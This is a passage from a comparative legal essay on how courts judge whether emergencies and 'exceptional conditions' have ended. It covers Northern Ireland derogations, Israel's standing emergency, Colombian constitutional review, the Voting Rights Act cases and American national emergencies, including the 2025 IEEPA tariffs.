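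His objection is convincing as a criticism of the Supreme Court's order. It is less clear that a government's word should always settle whether an emergency is over, since a government can have political reasons to announce an end too early or to delay one. The states could have tried to show that the CDC was wrong about the virus, but they mostly argued about procedure. The policy lapsed on May 11, 2023, along with the federal public health emergency for COVID-19. A week later the Supreme Court disposed of the case as moot, without deciding whether the states could have joined it.

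## Repeatedly renewed emergencies: Northern Ireland, Israel and Colombia

In California, an emergency continues until the governor or the legislature ends it. Other laws require officials to decide at regular intervals whether emergency measures should continue, which gives a challenger a recent decision to contest. In the 1990s, the United Kingdom renewed its law on detaining terrorist suspects every year, largely because of the violence in Northern Ireland. Israel's parliament has kept renewing an emergency that dates from 1948. A Colombian president can extend an emergency over public order only twice, and the country's Constitutional Court reviews each extension even if nobody sues.

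### The European test of a public emergency

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some of the rights in the treaty, which is called derogation. Article 15 allows this only during a war "or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government must tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the treaty, what it is doing and why, and report when it stops.

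The European Court of Human Rights asks whether an emergency exists and, if so, whether the measure is strictly required. On both questions it allows governments a "margin of appreciation", or room to judge for themselves, because national officials are closer to events than international judges.

Britain first derogated over Northern Ireland in 1957 and withdrew the derogation in 1984, according to Statewatch's *PTA Ruling* (1993). In November 1988 the European Court held in *Brogan* that police had kept four terrorist suspects too long without bringing them before a judge. Even the shortest detention, four days and six hours, broke the treaty. The government could have brought judges into the process, but the next month it derogated again and said it was still looking for a way to involve them. The timing suggests that it wanted to keep a power it had just lost, whether or not the danger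 had grown. The Court nevertheless upheld the new derogation by 22 votes to 4 in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993).

### Marshall's argument that the violence had faded

In February 1998 a military patrol and a police officer arrested Gary Marshall, of Lurgan, Northern Ireland. Police questioned him about a murder and other paramilitary crimes, and released him without charge six days later. He saw his solicitor ten times during his detention but was not brought before a judge, because a government minister had approved both extensions. He complained to Strasbourg that any emergency was by then effectively over.

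The official figures before the Court counted people the conflict had killed or injured:

| Year | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 84 | 824 |
| 1994 | 62 | 825 |
| 1995 | 9 | 937 |
| 1996 | 15 | 1,419 |
| 1997 | 22 | 1,237 |
| 1998 | 55 | 1,564 |

The main paramilitary groups had called ceasefires in 1994. Marshall pointed out that the army had since closed bases and the police were using their emergency powers less. He argued that the risk of renewed violence did not justify keeping the derogation, since the government could respond to a new outbreak if one came. He also thought the judges should allow the government much less discretion because Northern Ireland had been under emergency rule almost continuously since 1971. The government answered that there had been thirteen murders and numerous bombings in the seven weeks before his arrest.

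In *Marshall v. The United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected Marshall's complaint at the admissibility stage as "manifestly ill-founded". The court said that "special vigilance" was required because nearly nine years separated his detention from those in *Brannigan and McBride*. It accepted that violence had decreased, but found that the threat remained, that paramilitary groups could still kill on a wide scale, and that the murders of early 1998 confirmed there had been "no return to normality". It also accepted the government's earlier reason for keeping judges out of detention decisions: Northern Ireland's judiciary was small, open to attack and in need of public confidence in its independence.

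Thirteen murders in seven weeks is good evidence of a continuing danger, but the Court's reasoning from it is less convincing. Article 15 requires a threat to the life of the nation, and a place can be far from normal without facing one. The Court also didn't explain how to read the yearly figures. Between 1994 and 1997, deaths fell by nearly two thirds while injuries rose by half, so whether the emergency seemed to be easing depended on which figure a judge used. Much of the 1998 total came after Marshall's release.

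The "special vigilance" is hard to see in the ruling. The Court relied on an independent reviewer's annual examinations of the law and on Parliament's debates about it. Marshall had argued that the reviews never seriously examined whether the derogation was still needed, and the reviewer himself had repeatedly said that judges ought to be involved in detention decisions. The government had withdrawn the derogation in February 2001, before the ruling, so the judges could have ruled for Marshall without taking away any power the government was still using. Instead, they cited the withdrawal as a sign that the government had kept the matter under review.

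Challengers have had more success with the question of whether a measure is strictly required, as in the Belmarsh judgment of 2004.

### Thirteen years of supervision in Israel

Israel has been in a declared emergency since its founding. Its Basic Law on the government, which has constitutional rank, allows the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to declare an emergency for up to a year at a time and to renew it. A declaration lets the government issue emergency regulations and keeps in force older laws that apply only during an emergency. The most important, from 1957, gives ministers control over goods and services, and governments have used it to order striking workers back to their jobs. Even laws on apprentices and young workers depended on the emergency. The Knesset could not simply let the declaration lapse, because many ordinary rules would have lapsed with it.

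In 1999, during a fairly calm period, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the Supreme Court to order an end to the emergency, arguing that no extreme situation justified the declaration. The Knesset's lawyers defended the declaration but said ministries were already rewriting the laws that depended on it. The Court required the state to explain itself and to report on that work.

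A Palestinian uprising began in the autumn of 2000, and in 2003 the judges asked whether they should dismiss the petition for the time being. ACRI refused to withdraw it. In August 2006 the judges wrote that they should neither dismiss the petition nor decide it yet. They believed that the emergency continued, but that the government was using it to keep laws in force that the Knesset could have replaced with ordinary legislation long before.

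The Court held twelve hearings and issued more than thirty decisions. According to the state's last report, in November 2011, officials had revoked 91 of the 160 orders under the 1957 law and expected to revoke dozens of the remaining 69. The Knesset had replaced emergency laws on searches and shipping. ACRI thought this was too slow, and in February 2012 it asked the Court to revoke the declaration after a six-month delay to give the state time to prepare.

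The Court dismissed the case in May 2012, thirteen years after it began, according to ACRI's *Supreme Court Rejects Petition to End Continual State of Emergency* (2012). Justice Elyakim Rubinstein wrote in the Supreme Court of Israel's *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. The Knesset* that the petition had served its purpose. He listed the 2006 war in Lebanon, the fighting in Gaza, the Arab Spring and threats from Iran and Hezbollah, and he doubted that judges could assess such dangers better than the security agencies. But he also said that nothing could justify using the declaration for matters that needed ordinary laws. Dorit Beinisch, the Court's former president, agreed with him and called the reform "too little and too slowly". Both left ACRI free to return to court if the reform stalled.

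The state had begun the reform before ACRI sued, so the Court was not responsible for all of it. But having to report to a judge every few months gives officials a reason to keep working, and Rubinstein thought the petition had contributed significantly. The judges could press for change because both sides agreed that the old laws had to go. Beinisch said the judges had found it practical to separate the declaration from the uses the state made of it. This resembles the Australian approach in *Foster*, where the judges asked whether particular rules still served defence, but the Israeli judges supervised a reform and struck nothing down.

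The delay weakened ACRI's claim that there was no emergency. The claim was strongest in 1999, and by the time the Court ruled, Israel had been through an uprising and two wars. When a court postpones a question about present conditions, those conditions may change before it rules. The reform also had a drawback, because a search power in an ordinary law can last indefinitely, while one that depends on an emergency should, at least in theory, expire with it. The Knesset has continued to renew the declaration since the ruling.

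### Automatic review in Colombia

Under Colombia's constitution of 1886, governments kept the country under a state of siege almost permanently. The constitution of 1991 tried to prevent this. If a grave disturbance of public order threatens the state and the police can't deal with it with their ordinary powers, the president may declare a "state of internal commotion" for up to 90 days. He may extend it for another 90 days, and for a final 90 if the Senate first gives a favourable opinion. A separate power covers economic, social and ecological emergencies.

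The president must send these declarations to the Constitutional Court, along with the decrees he issues under them. In *C-063/03* (2003), the Court claimed the power to review extensions in substance as well as form. For an economic emergency, it first asks whether the facts are real, new, extraordinary and unforeseeable. It then checks the president's assessment of how serious they are, and whether ordinary powers would be enough. For internal commotion, it will reject his assessment if it is arbitrary or plainly wrong.

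President Álvaro Uribe declared a state of internal commotion in August 2002 because of attacks by armed groups, and extended it in November. He asked the Senate to approve a second extension on December 16, received approval on December 20, and issued the extension on February 5, 2003. Two days later, a bomb exploded at El Nogal, a club in Bogotá. A court would have had difficulty finding that the violence had ended.

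In *Sentencia C-327/03* (2003), the Corte Constitucional struck down the second extension because of how the Senate had approved it. The majority held that the constitution requires a reasoned opinion from the Senate on whether the original circumstances persist. The senators had only approved the president's request, without a report and without recording the number of votes. They had also voted far too early, when the first extension was less than half over. A minister had assured them that things were unlikely to change dramatically in two and a half months. But the Court said the senators had to judge conditions near the date of the extension, and in December they could only guess about February. Holmes had made the same distinction between present facts and prophecy in *Chastleton*. The government argued that Congress would not be sitting in January or February. The Court answered that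 the president could have called a special session, as he did from February 5 for other business.

The majority stressed that it could check whether the Senate had given an opinion, but not whether the opinion was right. That restraint makes the ruling easier to defend, but a Senate with a majority loyal to the president could get around it by writing a few pages of reasons in January and giving him the same result. India's rules since 1978 also require parliamentary votes, and *C-327* suggests how a court might require such a vote to address the facts.

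The case also produced two arguments that an emergency can end while the danger continues. Gustavo Gallón, of the Colombian Commission of Jurists, told the Court that the armed groups had behaved in the same way for more than thirty years. He said their attacks were extremely serious but called for lasting reforms and better use of ordinary powers. Some of the judges wrote separately that if a change in the law during an emergency gives the president ordinary tools for the problem, the circumstances are no longer the same and he may not extend the emergency. A court can check this fairly easily, because a judge can read a new statute more reliably than she can measure a threat.

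In *C-328/96* (1996), the Corte Constitucional also reasoned that an extension was justified because nobody could yet measure whether the emergency measures had worked.

### The emergencies of 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Gustavo Petro declared a state of internal commotion in Catatumbo, a region on the Venezuelan border, and in some neighbouring areas. On April 29, Colombia's Corte Constitucional announced that it had upheld the declaration only in part (*Comunicado 14*, 2025). *Sentencia C-148/25* (2025) allowed the emergency to rest on the recent escalation of fighting and attacks on civilians, and on a wave of forced displacement that had overwhelmed the authorities, but not on the decree's other grounds. The Court thus accepted that an old conflict can produce a new emergency if it gets sharply worse.

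Petro declared a 30-day nationwide economic emergency on December 22, 2025, after Congress refused to pass his financing bills. The decree listed eight reasons, including unpaid court judgments, winter storms, limits on borrowing and the cost of obeying the Court's orders on health spending. The Court asked for evidence on January 14 and heard from ten experts. One calculated that the expenses in the decree came to only 2.87% of the national budget. Another agreed that the finances were in serious trouble but said this was not new.

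On January 29, 2026, the Court suspended the decree until it could give a final ruling (Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 01* (2026)). The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026), dated April 9, struck the decree down. Seven of the eight reasons given for the emergency described problems that the government had known about or could have foreseen, and the eighth, worsening security, belonged under internal commotion. The judges said that a president should expect that Congress may reject a tax bill, so a rejection can't be an emergency. They did not consider how serious the situation was. Decrees that depended on the emergency became vulnerable too, and the Court later struck down one of them, Decree 1474, solely because its legal basis had gone.

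### Which design gave judges the most influence

Of the three countries, Colombia's judges had the most influence. Review there is automatic, so it doesn't require a plaintiff with a live complaint. That requirement defeated the Orange County board and ended the Alien Enemies Act case in the Fifth Circuit. Colombia's government must give its reasons and evidence within weeks, and it writes its declarations with the judges in mind. The text of Función Pública's *Decreto 62 de 2025* (2025), which declared the Catatumbo emergency, cites six of the Court's earlier rulings on what such a decree must contain.

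Yet the rulings came late. Uribe's extension had about a week left when the Court struck it down on April 29, 2003. The Catatumbo ruling came after the first 90 days had passed. The 30-day economic emergency had expired about a week before the Court suspended it. That suspension still mattered because the measures a president takes in an emergency can outlast it, and El Cronista's *Corte Constitucional suspende decreto de emergencia económica del gobierno de Gustavo Petro* reported that the Court would have to decide whether taxpayers should get their money back. But the constitution's time limits probably do more than the judges to stop a state of internal commotion from becoming permanent, since even a president who wins every case must end it after 270 days.

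Colombia's requirement that a crisis be new makes it harder for a government to keep governing by emergency powers, but it could also deny those powers to a government facing an old, severe danger that ordinary law cannot handle. Gallón treated thirty years of violence as a reason to deny that there was an emergency, but the European judges in *Marshall* treated Northern Ireland's long history of violence as part of the emergency. Rubinstein quoted an earlier Israeli judge who saw the emergency's length as a sign of how unusual the country's position was.

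Critics often object that automatic review draws courts into politics. After the final ruling, which was decided six to two, Petro said "They want to strangle us because we are a different government", according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Petro emergency decree unconstitutional*. The Court also had to decide whether the cost of obeying its own health orders could count as an emergency, which put it in an awkward position.

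The objection is weaker than it looks. The Colombian court can't choose which emergency declarations it reviews, so it can't fairly be accused of seeking a conflict with the president. It has ruled against both Uribe, on the right, and Petro, on the left, and it upheld part of Petro's Catatumbo declaration. The Israeli judges had more freedom to avoid a confrontation, and they left the main question undecided for thirteen years, which suited the government.

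The suspension in January 2026 is harder to defend in this way, because the Court chose to act before its final ruling. Colombia One's *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency* (2026) cited press reports that the Court had never before suspended an economic emergency decree. An opinion article, Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad*, argued that the suspension had no legal basis. The judges had a practical reason to act early, since a final ruling often comes too late to prevent harm. But when a court has to change its own procedure to rule in time, a president can argue more convincingly that it is acting politically than if the constitution had given it that power from the start.

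## The Voting Rights Act: a court finds that exceptional conditions have passed

Colombia's Constitutional Court usually reviews an emergency when it is only weeks or months old, but the exceptional measure that the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in 2013 was almost fifty years old. This part of the Voting Rights Act required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. Congress passed it in 1965 for five years and then kept it in force. The Court ended the requirement by five votes to four because Congress was still using facts from the 1960s and 1970s to choose which places it covered.

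Although no one had declared an emergency, the Court first upheld the measure as a response to "exceptional conditions". Racial discrimination in voting was nearly a century old in 1965, so it probably would not have met Colombia's requirement that a crisis be new. The county that sued in 2010 argued that the exceptional conditions had passed, much as the landlords in *Chastleton* had argued that a housing shortage had ended. But conditions might have improved because the measure was working, a difficulty that had hardly arisen in the wartime cases.

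### Five years that became sixty-six

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race and lets Congress enforce the ban by "appropriate legislation". From the 1890s, southern states used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from registering. Federal lawyers could sue, but one case might take 6,000 hours of work on registration records, and a state that lost could switch to a new device. Texas, for example, barred Black voters from primary elections and lost in the Supreme Court in 1927. It tried a slightly different ban, lost again in 1944, and was back in the Court over a third version in 1953.

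Congress responded in 1965 with preclearance. A covered state had to send each proposed change in its voting rules to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or ask a court of three judges in Washington to approve it. The state had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race, and until it did, the old rule stayed in force. The coverage formula applied to any state or county that had used a voting test in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered or fewer than half voted in that year's presidential election. Six southern states met both conditions, along with 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona.

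South Carolina immediately challenged the Act. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it as an appropriate remedy for discrimination that persisted "on a pervasive scale". The justices accepted that preclearance was an unusual use of federal power, but reasoned that exceptional conditions could justify otherwise inappropriate laws. They thought the formula made sense because voting tests were used to exclude Black voters, which lowered turnout.

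Congress renewed preclearance in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time until 2031. The first two renewals added places that met similar conditions in 1968 or 1972, but Congress did not change the formula after that. Coverage therefore depended on historical facts that could not change, such as whether a state had a literacy test in 1964. Kingston, by contrast, can lose its power to regulate rents when a new survey finds more empty flats. A covered government could end its coverage only through "bailout", which required a clean record for ten years. Nearly 200 local governments had bailed out by 2013.

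The Supreme Court upheld the first three renewals. After the fourth, a Texas utility district asked to bail out or, failing that, to have preclearance declared unconstitutional. In *Northwest Austin Municipal Util. Dist. No. One v. Holder* (2009), the Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the bailout rules broadly enough to let the district apply. But it warned that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs", while acknowledging that the Act itself was responsible for much of the improvement. Congress did not change the formula in the four years after the warning.

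### *Shelby County*

Shelby County, Alabama, could not bail out, because the Attorney General had recently objected to voting changes proposed there. It sued instead, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied heavily on registration figures that Congress had seen before the 2006 renewal. They give the percentage of each group registered to vote in the six states first covered, and the gap in percentage points:

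| State | Black registration, 1965 | White lead, 1965 | Black registration, 2004 | White lead, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3 | 49.9 | 72.9 | 0.9 |
| Georgia | 27.4 | 35.2 | 64.2 | −0.7 |
| Louisiana | 31.6 | 48.9 | 71.1 | 4.0 |
| Mississippi | 6.7 | 63.2 | 76.1 | −3.8 |
| South Carolina | 37.3 | 38.4 | 71.1 | 3.3 |
| Virginia | 38.3 | 22.8 | 57.4 | 10.8 |

Roberts added that in 2012 Black turnout was higher than white turnout in five of these states. The Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Roberts accepted that voting discrimination still existed, but objected that Congress had kept a formula based on forty-year-old facts that had "no logical relation to the present day". Congress had banned literacy tests nationwide decades earlier, yet their use in the 1960s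 still determined which states needed permission to move a polling place.

The figures show a transformation, but Roberts overstated it when he wrote that the racial disparity no longer existed, since Virginia's gap was still almost eleven points. The 2012 turnout figures also come from a single election, in which Barack Obama, the first Black president, was running.

The Court held only that the formula was unconstitutional. It did not rule on preclearance itself, and said Congress could write a new formula as a first step towards showing that "exceptional conditions still exist". Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority but thought its reasoning made preclearance unconstitutional too. Formally, the case was about whether a measure still fitted a problem, which judges find easier to decide than whether the problem has gone. But Roberts also made a finding of fact when he wrote that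 there was "no denying" that the original conditions no longer characterized voting in the covered places.

In practice the distinction made little difference, because without a formula preclearance applied to no jurisdiction. Congress was unable to update the formula in the decade after the ruling, John Dinan notes in his introduction to *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*. Yet Congress had renewed preclearance in 2006 by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. By contrast, when the Australian High Court ended petrol rationing, most of the states handed over the necessary powers within months. A court that ends a measure and invites the legislature to replace it takes a larger risk if the legislature may be too divided to respond.

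The large record did not save the renewal either. Congress had held 21 hearings and collected more than 15,000 pages of evidence, but Roberts said that Congress had not used this evidence to shape the formula. His point is fair, and it matters to anyone drafting a renewal, because a court may treat new evidence as irrelevant if the legislature keeps the old criteria.

### Ginsburg's umbrella

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting with three others, thought the Court should have asked only whether Congress had chosen a rational means of protecting the vote. She complained that Roberts never identified a standard of review. She also argued that a renewal should be easier to justify than the original law, because Congress could rely on the earlier record as well as the new one and had already committed itself to reexamining the evidence by setting an expiry date.

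Her main argument was that improvement under preclearance was no reason to end it. Ending it because it was working, she wrote, was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Demanding evidence as stark as that of 1965 would trap Congress, because opponents would call preclearance unnecessary if it worked and there was little discrimination to report, and useless if it failed and there was plenty.

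Roberts objected that if the government could always credit deterrence for a state's good behaviour, no court could ever find preclearance out of date, however clean the state's record became.

Both objections are sound, because harm under a control may be low either because the control is working or because there would be little harm without it. Suppose officials in one county would attempt twenty discriminatory changes in a decade and preclearance stops nineteen. In a second county, officials have mostly lost interest in discriminating and attempt one change, which preclearance fails to stop. Voters in each county suffer one discriminatory change, so a judge who counts only the harm cannot tell the counties apart, although ending preclearance would be disastrous in the first and nearly harmless in the second.

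Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that explanation is true. Low harm is very likely if the danger has gone, but also if the danger remains and the control is highly effective. So the better a control works, the less a court can learn from low harm about whether the danger remains. Low harm does count against a third possibility, that the danger remains and the control is useless, but nobody in *Shelby County* argued that.

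Ginsburg's umbrella comparison assumes that the danger remains, since it describes a person who knows that it is raining. That person can usually check by holding out a hand. A court needs a similar way to observe the danger without waiting for the harm that the control is meant to prevent. Ginsburg accepted in a footnote that an "unsupported assertion" about deterrence could not justify a remedy forever, so the two sides disagreed less about the logic than about whether Congress had such evidence of the danger.

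### Evidence about the danger itself

The voting changes that officials attempted are one source of evidence on whether those conditions had passed. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory, and local governments altered or withdrew more than 800 others after the department asked about them. In 2001 the mayor and all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates came forward. The department required the town to hold an election, and voters chose its first Black mayor.

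Ginsburg stressed that there were more objections between 1982 and 2004 (626) than between 1965 and 1982 (490). But the later period is longer, so the yearly rates are nearly the same, at about 28 and 29. The falling percentage that Roberts cited is not decisive either, because it can drop when states submit many more harmless changes or when officials stop proposing changes they expect to be blocked. In 2000 the Court itself had narrowed the grounds for objecting to new district maps, which may explain part of the fall. Frequent attempts at discrimination are good evidence that the danger persists, but rare attempts could mean either that the danger has passed or that the law is deterring them.

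Comparing covered places with uncovered ones is more informative. Section 2 of the Act bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide, so plaintiffs can sue under it in both. The Katz study, which Ginsburg cited, counted these lawsuits from 1982 to 2004. Covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56% of the successful suits, nearly four times as many per person as elsewhere. If the underlying danger had been equal, covered places should have had fewer per person, because preclearance would already have stopped the most blatant measures. This is the best evidence in the case that the danger remained, and Roberts barely discussed it.

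The evidence did not support every part of the formula. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in the appeals court, separated the figures by state. He found that the five worst uncovered places had worse records than eight of the covered ones, and that Arizona and Alaska had had no successful reported suits in 24 years. He thought a narrower formula that covered Alabama and a few others might be defensible. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it suggests that the exceptional conditions had passed in some states but not in others. Ginsburg would have decided the case on Alabama's record alone, which was among the worst. Roberts replied that a bad record did not prevent a challenge to the formula, just as a driver stopped under a policy of pulling over redheads may challenge the policy even if his licence has expired.

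A court can also learn from times when a control fails. In 2008 Calera, a city in Shelby County, proposed new districts that would have eliminated its only majority-Black one. The Attorney General objected, but the city held the election anyway, and the district's Black councilman lost his seat. The federal government had to sue to restore the district. Calera thus ignored preclearance in the same county that was asking the Court to end it, though one city's conduct cannot show how the others would behave.

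Congress could have produced stronger evidence by releasing places in stages and watching what they did. Bailout came close to this, but the places that left had already behaved well for ten years, so their conduct afterwards is weak evidence of how the others would behave.

The ruling ended preclearance everywhere at once. The National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder* says the ruling cleared the way for many new voting laws, including a photo identification requirement that Texas announced within 24 hours. That speed suggests preclearance had been restraining Texas. It does not show how many people the ID requirement kept from voting, or that states which had never needed approval were behaving differently.

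A researcher would measure the effect on turnout by comparing the gap between white and Black turnout before and after 2013 in the formerly covered counties, then subtracting the change over the same years in similar counties that were never covered. This comparison could still mislead. Obama's candidacies probably raised Black turnout in 2008 and 2012, so a wider gap afterwards could partly reflect his absence from the ballot, especially if his effect was larger in the South. New restrictions might also prompt turnout campaigns, which would hide the burden on those who vote. Turnout figures also would not show whether a district map makes Black votes count for less, the kind of discrimination that most worried Congress in 2006.

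### Time and the permanent part of the Act

In 2013 Roberts emphasized that the ruling did not affect Section 2's permanent, nationwide ban. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court applied similar reasoning about the passage of time to that section. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. The Court held, six to three, that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because Section 2, properly read, had never required the extra district.

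Justice Samuel Alito based the ruling mainly on the statute's wording and the limits of Congress's power. But he also revised the test courts had used since 1986, and the first reason he gave was "vast social change", especially in the South. Plaintiffs must now focus on present-day intentional discrimination, and older discrimination carries "much less weight". He said an earlier case had left open whether race-based districting under Section 2 could "extend indefinitely into the future". A law with no expiry date can therefore lose some of its force as conditions change, without a vote in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* describes the ruling as the third time in thirteen years that the Roberts Court had narrowed a key provision of the Act.

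Alito wrote that if evidence of intentional discrimination has become hard to find, "that is cause for celebration". Scarce evidence was a somewhat better sign that discrimination had declined in 2026 than in 2006, because states had by then gone almost thirteen years without preclearance. But Section 2 was still in force, and the threat of a lawsuit may have deterred some discrimination. Alito also noted that Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections, both nationally and in Louisiana. If he meant the first two, in 2008 and 2012, the figures come from before the Court ended preclearance.

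The new test will also make discrimination harder to measure. Plaintiffs must show that race rather than party explains a map, which is difficult where most Black voters support one party. If successful lawsuits become rarer after 2026, it could be because states discriminate less or because discrimination has become harder to prove, so a count like the one in the Katz study would no longer be a reliable measure of how much states discriminate.

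## American national emergencies and the tariffs of 2025

Congress had to pass a new law each time it wanted to keep preclearance, but a national emergency continues for as long as the President renews it, unless Congress passes a law to end it. American courts have almost never asked whether the danger behind an emergency has passed. In 2025 President Trump relied on national emergencies to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ended those tariffs in February 2026 without deciding whether there was any emergency.

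### Old declarations with new uses

When President Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for use in wartime. The country was at peace, so within days Congress amended the Act to cover any national emergency that a President declared. President Truman declared another emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The armistice came in July 1953, but nobody revoked the declaration, and later presidents used it for purposes that had little to do with Korea. They relied on it for the embargo on Cuba, and in 1968 President Johnson used it to limit American companies' investment abroad.

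People who broke emergency rules sometimes argued in court that the emergency no longer existed. Walter and Frances Spawr, who made laser mirrors in California, sold some to the Soviet Union in 1976. The ordinary export control statute had lapsed, and President Ford was keeping the controls in force under the 1917 Act. The Spawrs argued that no genuine emergency existed that year. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld their convictions and said that courts do not normally review such political questions.

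The wording of the Act helps to explain why. Its powers applied in any period of national emergency "declared by the President", so the declaration itself triggered them. A judge could check that a declaration existed, much as the English judges in *Willcock v Muckle* checked whether the government had made an order ending the wartime emergency.

### Nixon's import surcharge

In August 1971 President Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. The United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, and its gold reserves were shrinking. Nixon suspended these exchanges and put a 10% surcharge on many imports, which he lifted less than five months later. His proclamation cited two tariff laws, and the government relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act only after Yoshida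 International, a zipper importer, challenged the surcharge.

A specialized appeals court ruled for the government in *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), holding that the power to "regulate" imports in an emergency included the power to impose a limited surcharge. The judges said that courts will not normally review the "essentially political questions" of whether to declare or continue an emergency, but will review what a President does in response. They examined Nixon's surcharge and noted that it was temporary, covered only goods on which the United States had earlier agreed to lower its tariffs, and kept within rates that Congress had authorized.

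This division of labour is attractive, but a court that reviews only the response to an emergency will not notice when the emergency has ended. The surcharge had ended years before the ruling, so nobody needed to determine how long the payments emergency could have justified it.

### What the National Emergencies Act changed

In the 1970s, a Senate committee found four emergency declarations still in force, which kept about 470 provisions of emergency law available to presidents. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 deactivated most of these powers two years later and set rules for new emergencies. An emergency now lapses on its anniversary unless, in the preceding ninety days, the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. Each house must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Unlike California's statute, the Act does not require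 the executive to end an emergency when conditions allow.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each house, without the President's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot use such legislative vetoes, because a vote that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the President. Congress amended the Act to match in 1985. A President can now veto a resolution ending his own emergency, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him, so 34 senators are enough to keep the emergency going. Both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency over the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

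The six-monthly review has done little to make up for this. Congress ignored it for most of the Act's history, and an importer challenging the 1985 trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency had therefore lapsed. Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected that argument in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). He read the provision as giving members who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, rather than as ending the emergency if nobody tries. That chance also depends on each house's rules. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for any resolution against the emergencies behind the new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, so opponents could not use the Act's deadlines to force a vote. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 for a resolution to end the Canadian emergency, but the resolution went no further.

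A judge has no ordinary way to send a president's yearly renewal of an emergency back for better reasons, even though renewal seems a good time for a court to ask what danger remains. The test of whether a decision is reasonable on the record comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not apply to the President.

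Chief Justice John Roberts noted in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of emergencies using the economic powers described below were still in force that February. The full number is higher, because some emergencies rest on other statutes. The oldest, now nearly 47 years old, dates from November 1979, after Iranian students had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year, saying that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. The Indian Home Minister gave a similar reason in 1974 for continuing the war emergency. Bad relations are a poor test of an emergency, since they can last for generations. But hostility between the United States and Iran has continued, and a court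 asked to end the emergency would have to decide whether it concerned the hostages or Iran in general.

### The "unusual and extraordinary threat"

In 1977 Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime, although it let presidents continue existing measures, such as the Cuban embargo, from year to year. For other emergencies it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block, regulate or prohibit imports, exports and other dealings in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. The president may use the powers only to "deal with" that threat.

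These words seem to require more than a declaration. The House committee that worked on the bill wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief" and should not be confused with normal, continuing problems. On that reading, a threat could stop qualifying once it became part of ordinary life, even if it remained serious. But Congress did not say who decides whether a threat is unusual, or what happens when it no longer is.

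In February 2025 Trump invoked IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, citing an influx of illegal drugs that he said had created a public health crisis. In April he declared another emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits and imposed a tariff of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and within about a week of the April declaration the total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145%. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

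The drug emergency fit the ordinary meaning of "emergency" fairly well, since overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that overdose deaths had fallen by about 27% in 2024, before Trump took office. A court deciding whether that emergency was easing would have had to judge how much a falling death toll proved, as the European judges did in *Marshall*.

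### Can a persistent deficit be an emergency?

The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976. The small businesses that sued over the worldwide tariffs argued that a longstanding deficit was not an "unusual and extraordinary threat", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*. The President himself called the deficit "persistent", which seems to support part of their argument.

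Trump gave two answers in his order. The first was that the annual deficit in goods had grown by more than 40% in five years, to $1.2 trillion in 2024. The second was that years of deficits had cumulatively hollowed out American manufacturing and weakened supply chains. Damage that builds up over time can cause an emergency even if the condition behind it has not changed. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument about Catatumbo in 2025.

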